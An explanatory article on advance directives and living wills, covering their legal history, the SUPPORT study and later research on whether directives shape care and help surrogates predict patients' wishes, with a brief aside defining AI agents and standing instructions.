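# Advance directives and living wills in situations their authors did not foresee

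## What advance directives are and what they are supposed to do

In an advance directive, a person who can still make their own medical decisions states how others should make them once they no longer can. American lawyers and doctors developed the idea from the late 1960s, mainly for care at the end of life. By then, machines had begun to keep people alive who might not have wanted it.

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman is admitted to hospital with severe pneumonia, drowsy and too confused to follow a question. Her daughter is on the way. Eleven years ago, she signed a page in a lawyer's office asking that no machine keep her alive if she had no reasonable hope of recovery. Her doctors think that a week or so on a ventilator, which would breathe for her, might save her, but they cannot promise that or predict what state she would be in afterwards.

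The doctors use the woman's directive only if she lacks *capacity*, which is the ability to understand a particular decision, weigh it and communicate an answer at the time. If she has capacity, they ask her. Doctors judge capacity separately for each decision, so a patient who cannot follow an explanation of ventilation may still be able to choose who sits with her. *Literature Review on Advance Directives* (Wilkinson, Wenger and Shugarman, 2007), a review for the US health department, distinguishes capacity from competency, which is a legal status decided by a court.

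Her page is a *living will*, the kind of advance directive that gives instructions about treatment. A directive can also name a *proxy*, a person whom the patient formally appoints to decide for her, for example by a durable power of attorney (in England, a lasting power of attorney). American statutes often call the proxy an "agent". Some forms both give instructions and name a proxy. The woman's daughter is her proxy if the woman appointed her, and will probably decide as next of kin if the woman appointed nobody. A *surrogate* is anyone who decides for a patient without capacity, whether by appointment or by default. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many people think the appointment matters more than the instructions, because a proxy, unlike a document, can use the latest information.

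An advance directive can refuse treatment or request it, and the law treats the two differently. A doctor who treats a patient against her will commits battery, so a refusal takes effect without anyone's agreement. A request needs a doctor to agree that the treatment could help the patient. In English law, an advance refusal can bind doctors if it is specific enough, while a written request for treatment is only evidence for them to consider when deciding what is in the patient's best interests.

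Wilkinson and colleagues describe the purpose of advance directives as extending a patient's autonomy into the period when she can no longer exercise it, so that doctors and family reach the decision she would have reached herself. This is a demanding aim, because whether a week on a ventilator is worth a chance of survival with severe disability depends partly on medical facts but mostly on how she values the life she might wake up to.

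### From Kutner to the Patient Self-Determination Act

Luis Kutner, an Illinois lawyer, modelled the living will on the property will. He thought that patients should be able to control their treatment after losing the power to speak, just as people can control what happens to their house after death. He proposed the idea to the Euthanasia Society of America in 1967 and published it in *Due Process of Euthanasia* (1969). In their commentary *Decisions at the end of life*, the American physicians Emanuel and Scandrett (2010) trace the real force of the movement he started to the simple idea that patients have their own goals, which may differ from medicine's goals of curing disease and saving life. In their view, two decades of argument over forms and statutes then obscured this idea.

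California gave living wills legal force in 1976 with its Natural Death Act, the first law of its kind. In the same year the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the parents of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state (awake at times but with no sign of awareness), to have her ventilator removed. She continued to breathe without it and lived until 1985. Other states soon passed living-will laws, and then laws on proxies. By 2007 every state recognised an appointed proxy, but Massachusetts, Michigan and New York still had no statute on written instructions.

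Advance directives became a national issue in the United States through the case of Nancy Cruzan, who had not written one. She was 25 when she lost control of her car in Missouri in January 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and she entered a persistent vegetative state. She breathed unaided and was fed through a tube into her stomach. When her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, the staff refused to act without a court order. The main evidence of her wishes was that she had told a housemate, about a year before the accident, that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". A trial court accepted this, but the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the decision because the evidence was not "clear and convincing". In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled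 5–4 that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require that standard.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, for the majority, observed that Cruzan's remarks had not dealt with withdrawing treatment, or with food and water. He also argued that a state could place the risk of error on those who wanted to stop treatment, because wrongly stopping it cannot be undone. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, new evidence of the patient's wishes, a medical advance or a change in the law may still allow the mistake to be corrected. He conceded that the rule might have defeated wishes that Cruzan really held but had never fully expressed.

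Wrongly continuing treatment also does harm that cannot be undone, since nobody can give back the years a patient spent on treatment they did not want. Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that such a patient "may feel a captive of the machinery". She pointed out that few people leave explicit instructions, so states that consider only those instructions will often fail to honour what a patient wanted. She thought that naming a proxy was equally good evidence of a patient's wishes. The Court did not decide whether a state must follow a proxy's decisions.

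Cruzan's parents returned to court with more evidence, Missouri withdrew from the case, and a county judge found the proof clear and convincing. Doctors removed her feeding tube on 14 December 1990, and she died twelve days later. Within a month of the Supreme Court's ruling, the Society for the Right to Die, an advocacy group, had received about 300,000 requests for directive forms.

Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act in 1990, on the assumption that too few people had directives because they lacked information. The Act came into force in December 1991. It requires most hospitals, nursing homes, hospices and home health agencies to tell adult patients about their rights under state law to accept or refuse treatment and to make a directive. Staff must ask whether the patient has one and record the answer, and they may not discriminate against a patient who has none. Patients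 do not have to make a directive, and the Act does not cover individual doctors.

### How many people have one

In a 1988 American Medical Association survey that O'Connor cited, 15 per cent of the public had filled out a living will. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) put the figure at roughly 18 per cent, a little over twelve years after the Act took effect. In a more recent Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults, 31 per cent said they had a living will or advance directive (Lin and Horowitz, 2025, *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*).

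LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported a figure of 37 per cent from an analysis of 150 studies published between 2011 and 2016. Pew's lower figure does not necessarily mean a decline, because the analysts pooled studies of many different groups and counted proxy appointments as well as living wills, while Pew drew one sample to represent the whole adult population. Both figures are roughly a third.

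The share of people with a directive rises steeply with age. Lin and Horowitz found one among 44 per cent of people in their sixties, 64 per cent of those in their seventies and about eight in ten of those aged 80 or over, compared with a third or fewer of adults under 60. The share also rises with income: among people aged 70 and over, 78 per cent of those with upper incomes had a directive, compared with 59 per cent of those with lower incomes. Quinlan and Cruzan, whose cases shaped the law, were 21 and 25, in the age group least likely to have written a directive.

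### Five conditions for a living will to work

Having a document is only the start. Fagerlin and Schneider, who concluded that public policy should give up on living wills, asked what would have to be true for them to do what their advocates hope, and arrived at five conditions:

1. People must have living wills.
2. They must decide what treatment they would want if they lost capacity.
3. They must state that preference accurately and clearly.
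4. The living will must reach the people who are making the decisions.
5. Those people must understand the instructions and heed them.

An advance directive fails if any one of the five conditions is not met. As an illustration, if each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be met about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Predicting what treatment one will want is hard, partly because the answer can depend on how the treatment is described. In one experiment that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 elderly people considered the same medical scenario with the treatment described in different ways. They chose the treatment 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used the wording of an existing directive and 30 per cent when it was positive. Over three quarters changed their minds at least once. A person who fills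 in a form sees only one wording and cannot tell whether another would have changed their answer.

A more practical problem is getting the living will to the bedside. Of 182 patients who had completed one before entering hospital, only 26 per cent had charts that accurately recorded information about it, and 16 per cent had the form itself in the chart. Fagerlin and Schneider thought this the easiest of the five problems to fix, but considered the cost unjustified. Their figures date from when most American hospitals still kept paper charts, so they are weak evidence of how often directives go missing today.

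Following a living will requires three separate judgements: whether the patient has lost capacity, whether the situation the will describes has arisen, and what the will then requires. A directive is *applicable* if it covers the treatment and circumstances at hand, which is a separate question from whether it is authentic and still in force. For the woman with pneumonia, applicability is the only difficulty. Nobody doubts her signature, but her doctors have to decide whether a patient who might recover, to an unknown degree, has "no reasonable hope of recovery".

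Researchers have since tested these conditions in trials and hospital records, and judges have met them one patient at a time.

### Three ways an instruction can fail to fit

A living will can fail the person who signed it because its words are vague. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, the most common answer was just "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Cruzan's parents relied on the same word in court, without success. More careful drafting helps less than one would expect. Fagerlin and Schneider write that the earliest forms were too general to decide anything, so reformers wrote detailed questionnaires, with more questions than patients could understand. Reformers then tried the "values history", a record of a person's broad beliefs, but this again produced generalities that somebody else had to apply.

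Fagerlin and Schneider argue that property wills work tolerably well because most people have few possessions and few plausible heirs, lawyers have spent centuries settling what the standard phrases mean, and courts apply default rules when a will is unclear. Kutner's analogy fails here because a living will has to cover a far wider range of situations and has no comparable body of settled phrases.

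A clearly worded directive can still fail if the facts have changed since it was written. Medicine changes. Doctors developed the feeding tube that passes through the abdominal wall for long-term use in infants, and later, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount, it became common in old people with dementia. Someone who wrote about feeding tubes before that shift was writing about a different practice. The patient's circumstances also change. A ventilator may support a person through a short illness or replace failed lungs permanently. If the author pictured only permanent dependence, a flat refusal of ventilators would be clear and authentic, but quite possibly wrong for a week of pneumonia. The wording can't settle such cases, so doctors have to ask what the author was trying to avoid.

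Finally, **the author may have changed**. The woman might, for example, have a stroke five years after signing, lose the use of one arm, and find to her surprise that she likes her life. Fagerlin and Schneider report a meta-analysis of eleven studies in which 71 per cent of choices about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, with a range from 57 to 89 per cent. Nearly a third changed, in some cases within two years. People also have trouble recognising that their views have changed, which makes them less likely to revise the document.

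Some of these changes in preference are temporary. In one study, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a hospital stay and had nearly returned to its earlier level three to six months later, so it is unclear which preference a directive should record. Emanuel and Scandrett accept that serious illness can make people either more determined to stay alive or more willing to die, but they still defend planning because they see no better alternative. They suggest that patients tell their proxies how much to allow for a change of mind.

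A person who has capacity can easily revoke her directive if she changes her mind. Once she has lost capacity, someone else has to decide whether what she now seems to want counts against what she wrote. Psychiatric patients deliberately plan for this conflict when they write Ulysses contracts, in which they ask others to override their later refusals.

People other than patients also leave instructions for a time when nobody will consult them. An *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, files or code, also acts on instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. A *standing instruction* is one that a principal gives in advance to govern later cases without being consulted again.

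## What directives said and did in the SUPPORT study

Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act hoping that better-informed patients would make more directives. SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, tested the more ambitious idea that better information and more conversation would change the care patients received. Its researchers followed seriously ill patients who entered five American teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994. It was the largest study up to then of how directives affect such patients, according to Relias Media's *Advance directives have little impact on EOL care*.

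*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the main results. The study included 9,105 adults with at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47 per cent of them died within six months. For the first two years the researchers only observed the care of 4,301 patients. When one of these patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the doctor knew it only 47 per cent of the time. Doctors wrote nearly half of all do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death, and 38 per cent of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in an intensive care unit (ICU).

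Over the next two years the researchers ran a controlled trial with another 4,804 patients. They randomised doctors by specialty group, which put 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. Intervention doctors received estimates of each patient's chances of surviving up to six months, likely outcome from CPR and disability at two months. A specially trained nurse met the patient, the family and the staff repeatedly to draw out preferences, explain likely outcomes and encourage planning.

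None of the five outcomes the researchers targeted improved. Forty per cent of intervention patients discussed their CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37 per cent of controls. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no more often and no earlier for intervention patients (adjusted ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference), and these patients spent about as many days as controls in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death (0.97). Doctors' knowledge of which patients did not want resuscitation changed most, with a ratio of 1.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.49 included 1.

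The trial randomly assigned the nurse and the forecasts, but patients chose whether to write directives. Its failure is therefore evidence against the belief that more communication is enough, and only indirect evidence against directives. To learn what directives contributed, the SUPPORT researchers had to go back and read the medical records.

### From 4,804 patients to nine

Directives may have had no effect because nobody put them in the chart. Teno, Lynn and colleagues (1997) could check this in *Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients* because record-keeping improved greatly during the study. Staff recorded 6 per cent of patients' directives in the medical record before the Act. Afterwards they recorded 35 per cent, and an average of 78 per cent where a SUPPORT nurse was also at work.

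Having a directive made little difference to decisions about resuscitation. In the period after the Act, among patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation, 58 per cent of those with a directive had a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 54 per cent of those without one. Staff attempted resuscitation at 9 per cent of deaths among patients with directives and 17 per cent among those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 12 per cent of patients with a directive had talked to a doctor while completing it, and by the second week of the study only one doctor in four knew that the patient had one.

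In *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) examined what patients had written. They searched the records of all 4,804 patients from the trial and sorted the documents they found.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 4,804 |
| Patients with a directive in the medical record | 569 (with 688 documents) |
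| Documents with instructions beyond naming a proxy or the standard living-will text | 90 |
| Documents with specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment | 36 |
| Documents that directed forgoing it in the patient's current situation | 22 |
| Patients in that last group whose care was consistent with the instruction | 9 |

The last step has attracted the most attention but is the least reliable. In two of the 13 remaining cases, the patient may have changed the directive after talking with hospital staff. That leaves 11 of 22, or half, whose care potentially went against their instructions. With only 22 documents, the rate could easily have been quite different in another set of hospitals.

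Two-thirds of the 688 directives in the study were durable powers of attorney, and most of the others were standard living wills. Only about one in twenty contained a specific instruction about life-sustaining treatment. Patients who only name a proxy have deliberately left the decision to someone else, so the lack of instructions doesn't make their directives failures. But doctors in these hospitals who read a directive would rarely have found an answer to the question they faced.

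### Why a clear instruction can go unused

In 1998, some of the same researchers published a close study of 14 patients. All were in the intervention group, had reportedly written a directive, and had either fallen into a coma, had at most a 40 per cent chance of surviving two months, or died during that hospital stay. Each had a period of diminished capacity when doctors should have consulted the directive. Directives played an important part in five cases and a limited part in seven. In the other two, a relative had wrongly believed that the patient had one.

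The researchers found no case in which a doctor had unilaterally disregarded the patient's wishes. They gave three explanations, which often overlapped, for the directives' limited role. Some directives were vague or did not fit the clinical situation, and nobody had asked the patient what they meant. Some surrogates were absent, ineffectual or overwhelmed. In many cases, doctors and family did not yet see the patient as "absolutely, hopelessly ill", so they never treated the directive as applicable.

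Shapiro (2012), in *Advance Directives*, described a case in which the problems of an overwhelmed surrogate and an unclear document compounded each other. Shapiro, a sociologist, and a colleague had observed the decisions that relatives and others made for 205 patients without capacity in two ICUs at an Illinois teaching hospital. One patient's heart had stopped twice. When a doctor asked what she would have wanted, her husband took a form from his briefcase and refused to decide anything himself, because it was all on the paper. Her heart stopped a third time. A neurologist read the form but could not say whether she would end up in the coma it described, so he told her husband that such forms "rarely translate well to actual situations".

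A better form and a calmer husband would not have solved the problem of timing. Most living wills take effect only under a stated condition. The standard Illinois text, for example, applies when the attending doctor has judged that the patient has an incurable and irreversible condition and that death is imminent except for procedures that delay it. The instruction has no effect until someone makes that prognosis, and doctors and families are slow to make it. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an estimate that, on the day before death, the median patient with heart failure still has a 50 per cent chance of living another six months, because death usually comes from a sudden complication. A doctor who read that patient's living will that day could correctly conclude that it did not apply.

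By the time everyone agrees that a patient is dying, treatment usually looks pointless with or without a directive. In all 14 cases where doctors withheld or withdrew life-sustaining treatment, they had tried it first and had come to see the patient as hopelessly ill or actively dying. The directive did not apply for most of the illness and added little at the end. Doctors would probably treat the woman with pneumonia the same way. They would start the ventilator because she had some hope of recovery, and if that hope disappeared, they would propose stopping it whether or not she had signed a directive.

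Such delay isn't always a mistake. Just over half of SUPPORT's patients were alive after six months, so a doctor who declined to call a patient hopeless on admission would have been right more often than not, at least about the next half-year. In the cases where the directive mattered, a surrogate was available to argue for the patient, and the doctor was willing to reconsider the prognosis openly with the surrogate. With only 14 patients, the study can't establish how common each obstacle is, but it shows how an instruction that everybody respects may never be applied.

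### Why drafting goes wrong in both directions

Careful drafting did not fix directives, because vagueness was only one of their problems. Reformers moved from general statements to questionnaires and then to values histories, and each stage brought a new difficulty.

General wording leaves the decision to whoever reads it. *Hope for the Future* gives "Do not keep me alive with machines" as an example of the wishes that vague forms produce. The phrase could mean a week of ventilation, a lifetime of it, or both. One patient in Shapiro's study had told her mother she wanted aggressive treatment as long as she was "viable". Her mother never asked what that meant, and had to work it out with doctors as her daughter was dying of breast cancer.

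Specific wording removes that freedom, and does harm when the author has picked the wrong words. The Illinois power-of-attorney form that Shapiro saw had three optional boxes:

- no life-sustaining treatment if the proxy believes that its burdens outweigh its benefits;
- life-sustaining treatment unless the patient is in an irreversible coma;
- life-sustaining treatment to the greatest extent possible.

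One man had ticked the coma box on behalf of his mother, who had dementia and barely understood the form. Years later she was in intensive care with severe brain damage, and he assumed she was in a coma, but medically she was not. Hospital policy made the tick binding, so the doctor told him that aggressive care had to continue, even if she would not have wanted it. If he had left the form at home, as most families did, the problem would not have arisen.

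A longer questionnaire can reduce such accidents, but the number of questions grows quickly. Six illnesses and ten treatments make 60 combinations, even before adding questions about the chance of recovery or the length of treatment. Shapiro noticed that patients rarely addressed how long treatment would last. They refused dialysis or ventilators outright, without saying whether they would accept a few days of either.

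Values histories reintroduce the vagueness, and Fagerlin and Schneider cite Justice Holmes's line that general propositions do not decide concrete cases. For example, a woman who writes that she values her independence has not told her doctors whether she would accept a month in intensive care for a small chance of regaining it.

Fagerlin and Schneider compare writing a directive to drafting a statute. Legislators must decide what rule they want, imagine every circumstance in which it might apply, and find words that cover those circumstances and no others. They can't fully do any of these, so they leave some discretion to officials and rely on courts to interpret the result. A patient faces the same tasks with a printed form and perhaps a short conversation. Doctors do not act uniformly even on detailed instructions. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider quote, doctors considered a directive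 that listed particular treatments, named a proxy and followed a discussion with the patient. All were willing to withhold CPR, but only 80 per cent would withhold antibiotics and 13 per cent pain medication.

In Shapiro's study, 79 per cent of the patients who had ticked a box on a form in their chart avoided the problem by letting the proxy weigh burdens against benefits. This is probably the safest of the three options, and many ethicists recommend it. But it works because it leaves no instructions. The patient has not said what she counts as a burden, so the proxy must know her well enough to judge what she would want.

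### The case for abandoning living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider concluded from this record that, as public policy, no spending on living wills can be justified if they have no detectable effect on care. They cited a study of critically ill elderly patients in which those with and without directives had similar numbers of tests and operations, similar lengths of stay and similar costs. In another study, a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills. Hospitals had spent an estimated $101.6 million just to start complying with the Patient Self-Determination Act.

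Fagerlin and Schneider also looked for benefits beyond treatment. Living wills might start useful conversations, but when researchers recorded experienced doctors discussing directives with patients, the median discussion lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor did most of the talking. Living wills did seem to make patients and surrogates more confident, and in one study they reduced the distress of relatives who had recently withdrawn life support. Fagerlin and Schneider discount these benefits because the added confidence did not come with more accurate decisions. That seems too dismissive, since relief for a grieving family is worth something even if the document did nothing for the patient's autonomy.

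"Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" proposed ending the campaigns to have everyone sign a living will, repealing the Patient Self-Determination Act, and telling patients frankly how unlikely a living will is to work. It recommended telling patients who want some control over future decisions about durable powers of attorney instead. Appointing a proxy requires a simple, cheap form and one fairly familiar choice, fits what families already do, and leaves the decision to someone with up-to-date information. Many patients seem to want this kind of arrangement. In SUPPORT, 78 per cent preferred to leave final resuscitation decisions to their family and doctor.

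Fagerlin and Schneider would still recommend a living will to people whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is imminent, whose preferences are strong and specific, and who have special reasons to prescribe their own care. A man with advanced motor neurone disease who has decided against a permanent ventilator might be one. He has only a few situations to foresee and can ask his doctors about each, so he avoids most of the difficulty of drafting a living will.

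The evidence Fagerlin and Schneider cite against living wills also counts against powers of attorney, the alternative they prefer. The 14-patient study found surrogates who were missing or overwhelmed. Another study examined 39 cases in which a patient lacked capacity and had a living will in the record, and in 30 of them the person making decisions was not the one the patient had appointed. Accordingly, Fagerlin and Schneider claim only that powers of attorney "probably" improve decisions.

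### Later evidence that care matches directives

Six years later, Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death*. They used interviews from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, about 3,746 people aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. Of these, 42.5 per cent had needed decisions about treatment near the end of life, and 70.3 per cent of that group had lacked capacity. Of those without capacity, 67.6 per cent had a directive.

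Silveira and colleagues found that 83.2 per cent of people who had asked for limited care received it, and that 97.1 per cent of those who had asked for comfort care received that. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them got it. The odds of receiving all possible care were about a third as high for people with living wills as for people without them (adjusted odds ratio 0.33, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.56). Those who had appointed a proxy also had lower odds of receiving all possible care (0.54) and of dying in a hospital (0.72).

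The high matching rates are weaker evidence than they look. Shapiro calculates from the same study that 94 per cent of the relatives interviewed had chosen to forgo measures to prolong life. If so, a patient who wanted less than full treatment would probably have received it even if nobody had read the directive. The comparison with people who had no living will is more informative because it gives a baseline. But living wills were not assigned at random. A family that dreads a long death on machines may encourage a parent to sign a living will, and may also refuse the machines if there isn't one. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the survey recorded.

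Shapiro also doubts the measurements. The survey's interviewers relied on relatives to recall the directives, on average 13 months after the death, and never saw the documents. Of those relatives, 80 per cent had made the decisions themselves, so they had reason to remember a wish that matched what they had done. The answers also had to fit three broad categories. If a patient had refused life support only in an irreversible coma, and the family stopped it for some other reason, the survey could record both the wish and the care as "limited".

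Shapiro's team avoided the memory problem by reading the documents in the charts and watching the decisions, though in only one hospital. *Do Advance Directives Direct?* (2015), a later article based on those observations, compared patients with and without directives, adjusting for demographics and severity of illness. It reported few significant differences, all in cases where the directive was in the hospital chart.

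Economists have also studied the question through state laws, which patients do not choose the way they choose to write a directive. NBER's *Advance Directives and Medical Treatment at the End of Life* summarises a study of elderly Medicare beneficiaries who died between 1985 and 1995. Laws that gave doctors and hospitals stronger incentives to comply with directives reduced the chance of dying in an acute care hospital by 0.76 percentage points. The effect is small, but it is averaged over all the patients, including the many who had no directive.

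The later studies are good evidence that directives sometimes affect care, though the effect may be smaller than Silveira and colleagues' odds ratios suggest. We can learn much less from them about situations that a directive's author did not foresee. Everyone in Silveira and colleagues' sample had died, so it could not include a patient who recovered because her doctors judged that her living will did not apply. Suppose that the doctors of the woman with pneumonia read her page as a refusal and withheld the ventilator, and she died. Researchers using this method would count her among the people who asked for limited care and received it, even if she would gladly have accepted a week on the ventilator.

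## Whether a living will helps others predict a patient's choices

When the daughter of the woman with pneumonia reaches the hospital, the doctors will ask her what her mother would want. Ethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines it as the surrogate trying to reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if she had capacity, with a living will as an aid. Hospital records can't show how well this works, because the patient is too ill to say whether her daughter is right. Researchers therefore test pairs of people who both have capacity. The patient says what she would choose in an imagined illness, the surrogate separately predicts her answers, and the researchers count how often the predictions match.

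Surrogates predict patients' choices less accurately than most families would expect. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled the published studies and found that surrogates got the patient's choice wrong in about a third of cases. Howard and colleagues later cited studies in which surrogates were right 54 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

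Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, because most people's answers are similar. In *Advance directives for medical care* (1991), 405 outpatients surveyed in Boston said which treatments they would want in four situations involving coma, a persistent vegetative state or dementia. They refused treatment in 71 per cent of their answers, so a stranger who always predicted refusal would have been right that often. The surrogate studies used other patients and scenarios, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a surrogate can evidently be right two times in three without knowing much about the patient.

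### The ADVANCE trial

In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether a living will would make surrogates' predictions more accurate. For this experiment, the ADVANCE trial, they recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate the patient had chosen. Most surrogates were spouses (62 per cent) or children (29 per cent).

The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of five groups. In the control group, the surrogate made predictions without a living will. In the other four, the patient completed one and the surrogate read it before making predictions. Two of these groups used a scenario-based form, with questions about particular treatments in particular illnesses, and two used a values-based form, with questions about what matters to the patient more generally. For each form, pairs in one group discussed the patient's answers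 before the surrogate made predictions, and pairs in the other did not.

Every surrogate then predicted 36 of the patient's choices, covering four treatments in each of nine scenarios. The treatments included CPR and tube feeding. The scenarios included the patient's current health, emphysema, Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer, and a coma or stroke with little or no chance of recovery.

Fagerlin and Schneider report that surrogates who had no living will to read predicted patients' choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and that those who read one did no better. None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment.

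These conditions were easier than those in a hospital. The form was new, the surrogate had just read it, and nobody had to decide anything that day. Half of the pairs with a form had also discussed it. A daughter who reads her parent's eleven-year-old form in a hospital is unlikely to predict the parent's choices any better.

Among pairs in which the patient had no directive before the study, those who discussed the form felt more comfortable afterward and more convinced that the surrogate understood the patient. But a surrogate who is more confident but no more accurate may argue harder for the wrong choice, and doctors may be slower to question her.

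Smaller trials of conversations with proxies have had similar results. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes one in which 30 older women discussed their values with their proxies. These pairs agreed significantly more often than 30 control pairs on only three of 30 hypothetical decisions.

Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, tested a more intensive approach with 58 pairs at a Portuguese palliative care service. A doctor spent 40 to 50 minutes with each pair in the intervention group, going through the directive the patient had just completed. A month later, agreement about resuscitation had risen from 72 to 83 per cent in that group and fallen from 66 to 62 per cent in the control group. None of the changes was statistically significant, but with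 29 pairs in each group the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. A long talk with a doctor might still help where a form alone does not, at least for patients who are already seriously ill and have fewer situations to imagine.

### Why strangers learned more than families

In a companion study in the same issue of the journal, *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*, Coppola and colleagues (2001) asked doctors to predict the choices of elderly outpatients, again for four treatments in nine scenarios. Twenty-four were primary care doctors, who predicted for 82 of their own patients, and 17 were emergency and critical care doctors who had never met the patients. The doctors saw no living will, a values-based one or a scenario-based one.

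Without a living will to read, the emergency and critical care doctors were the least accurate group at predicting patients' choices. With the scenario-based form, they became significantly more accurate in some scenarios. The primary care doctors did not improve with either form. Family surrogates were more accurate than either group of doctors.

The simplest explanation is that a living will contains mostly information that people close to the patient already have but strangers lack. This suggests that doctors should ask the family first if they can, and that a living will is most useful when no relative or friend is available. Coppola and colleagues expected such situations to become more common, because American primary care doctors were withdrawing from hospital work and leaving decisions about life support to specialists who did not know the patient.

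The form's design also mattered. Doctors who did not know the patient predicted more accurately only with the scenario-based form, which comes close to stating the choice they have to predict. A values-based form leaves the doctor to infer that choice, which requires knowing the patient. This contrast is tentative, since it rests on 17 doctors and appeared in only some of the scenarios.

The families' accuracy is also hard to explain. If they already knew what the form said, they should have been right far more than 70 per cent of the time, and if they did not, reading it should have helped. Fagerlin and Schneider suggest that surrogates tend to follow their own treatment preferences, or an urgent wish to keep the patient alive. A wife who would never accept a feeding tube may read her husband's form and still expect him to refuse one too. The other possible explanation is that patients give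 different answers when asked again.

### Whether there is a settled preference to predict

Fagerlin and Schneider cite eleven studies in which 71 per cent of choices about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods as short as two years. If those figures carried over to the patients in the ADVANCE trial, a patient's own answers from two years ago would predict her present ones about as well as her surrogate does. Some of what looks like a surrogate's error may therefore be the patient's inconsistency, since even a surrogate who knew her perfectly would miss the answers that she might have given differently the next day.

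The wording of a question also makes a patient's choices hard to predict, even within a single day. The 201 elderly people accepted a treatment 12, 18 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers described it, although the medical facts were the same. A surrogate could predict the answer to one description correctly and be wrong about another. The daughter of the woman with pneumonia faces this problem. A doctor might offer her mother "a week on a machine to give her lungs a rest", or might mention a tube in the throat and the chance that it never comes out. Both descriptions would be honest, but her mother might have answered them differently.

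*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Earlier reviews found more stability, but Murali and colleagues attribute this to those reviews' reliance on studies that questioned patients only twice, a short time apart.

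Part of the difference comes from the method of counting. A patient counted as unstable if she changed her answer even once during a study, and where a study gave several estimates, the highest was used. A patient who changed her answer once in seven interviews therefore counted the same as one who changed it every time. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra interview, as one would expect if each interview gives patients another chance to change.

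But the review also found that the length of a study made no detectable difference to how much preferences changed. Longer studies should show more change if people's views drift steadily in one direction, so the views seem more likely to fluctuate around a middle position. One team questioned terminally ill patients every twelve hours and found that their will to live rose and fell with their health and mood. Another asked patients twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter had changed their goals. Fifteen studies are too few to be sure. But if views do fluctuate, the usual advice to review a living will every few years helps less than it seems to, because the new form also records what the patient thought on a single day.

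Some preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them how important they found six aims of care. For five of the aims, including comfort and independence, at least 80 per cent of people gave stable ratings, but only 61 per cent did for the sixth, extending life. This is a problem for living wills, which are mainly about whether to extend life. In patients with advanced cancer, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients* (2019) found that two-thirds had stable treatment preferences and that the rest changed in no consistent direction. Doctors therefore can't correct for the changes by assuming, for example, that people want more treatment as they get sicker.

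The evidence comes mostly from a narrow group of people. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a scoping review, found that most studies had followed white older adults living at home in North America or Europe.

### Adapting to illness

Preferences can change with experience as well as fluctuate. Healthy people often say they would rather die than live with a serious disability. Fagerlin and Schneider write that patients who become disabled but still have decision-making capacity often reject that preference after living with the disability. They quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and cancer and described illness as a negotiation in which one keeps settling for less and is surprised by how little is enough.

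Fagerlin and Schneider connect this with wider research on how badly people predict their own feelings. People misjudge how much they will enjoy an ice cream and how they will adjust to a tenure decision. When they imagine a misfortune, they concentrate on what they will lose, overlook the pleasures that will remain, and forget that they may find ways to cope. Someone who fills in a living will has to imagine such a misfortune, and she pictures the wheelchair or the feeding tube but not the visitors or the radio she could still enjoy.

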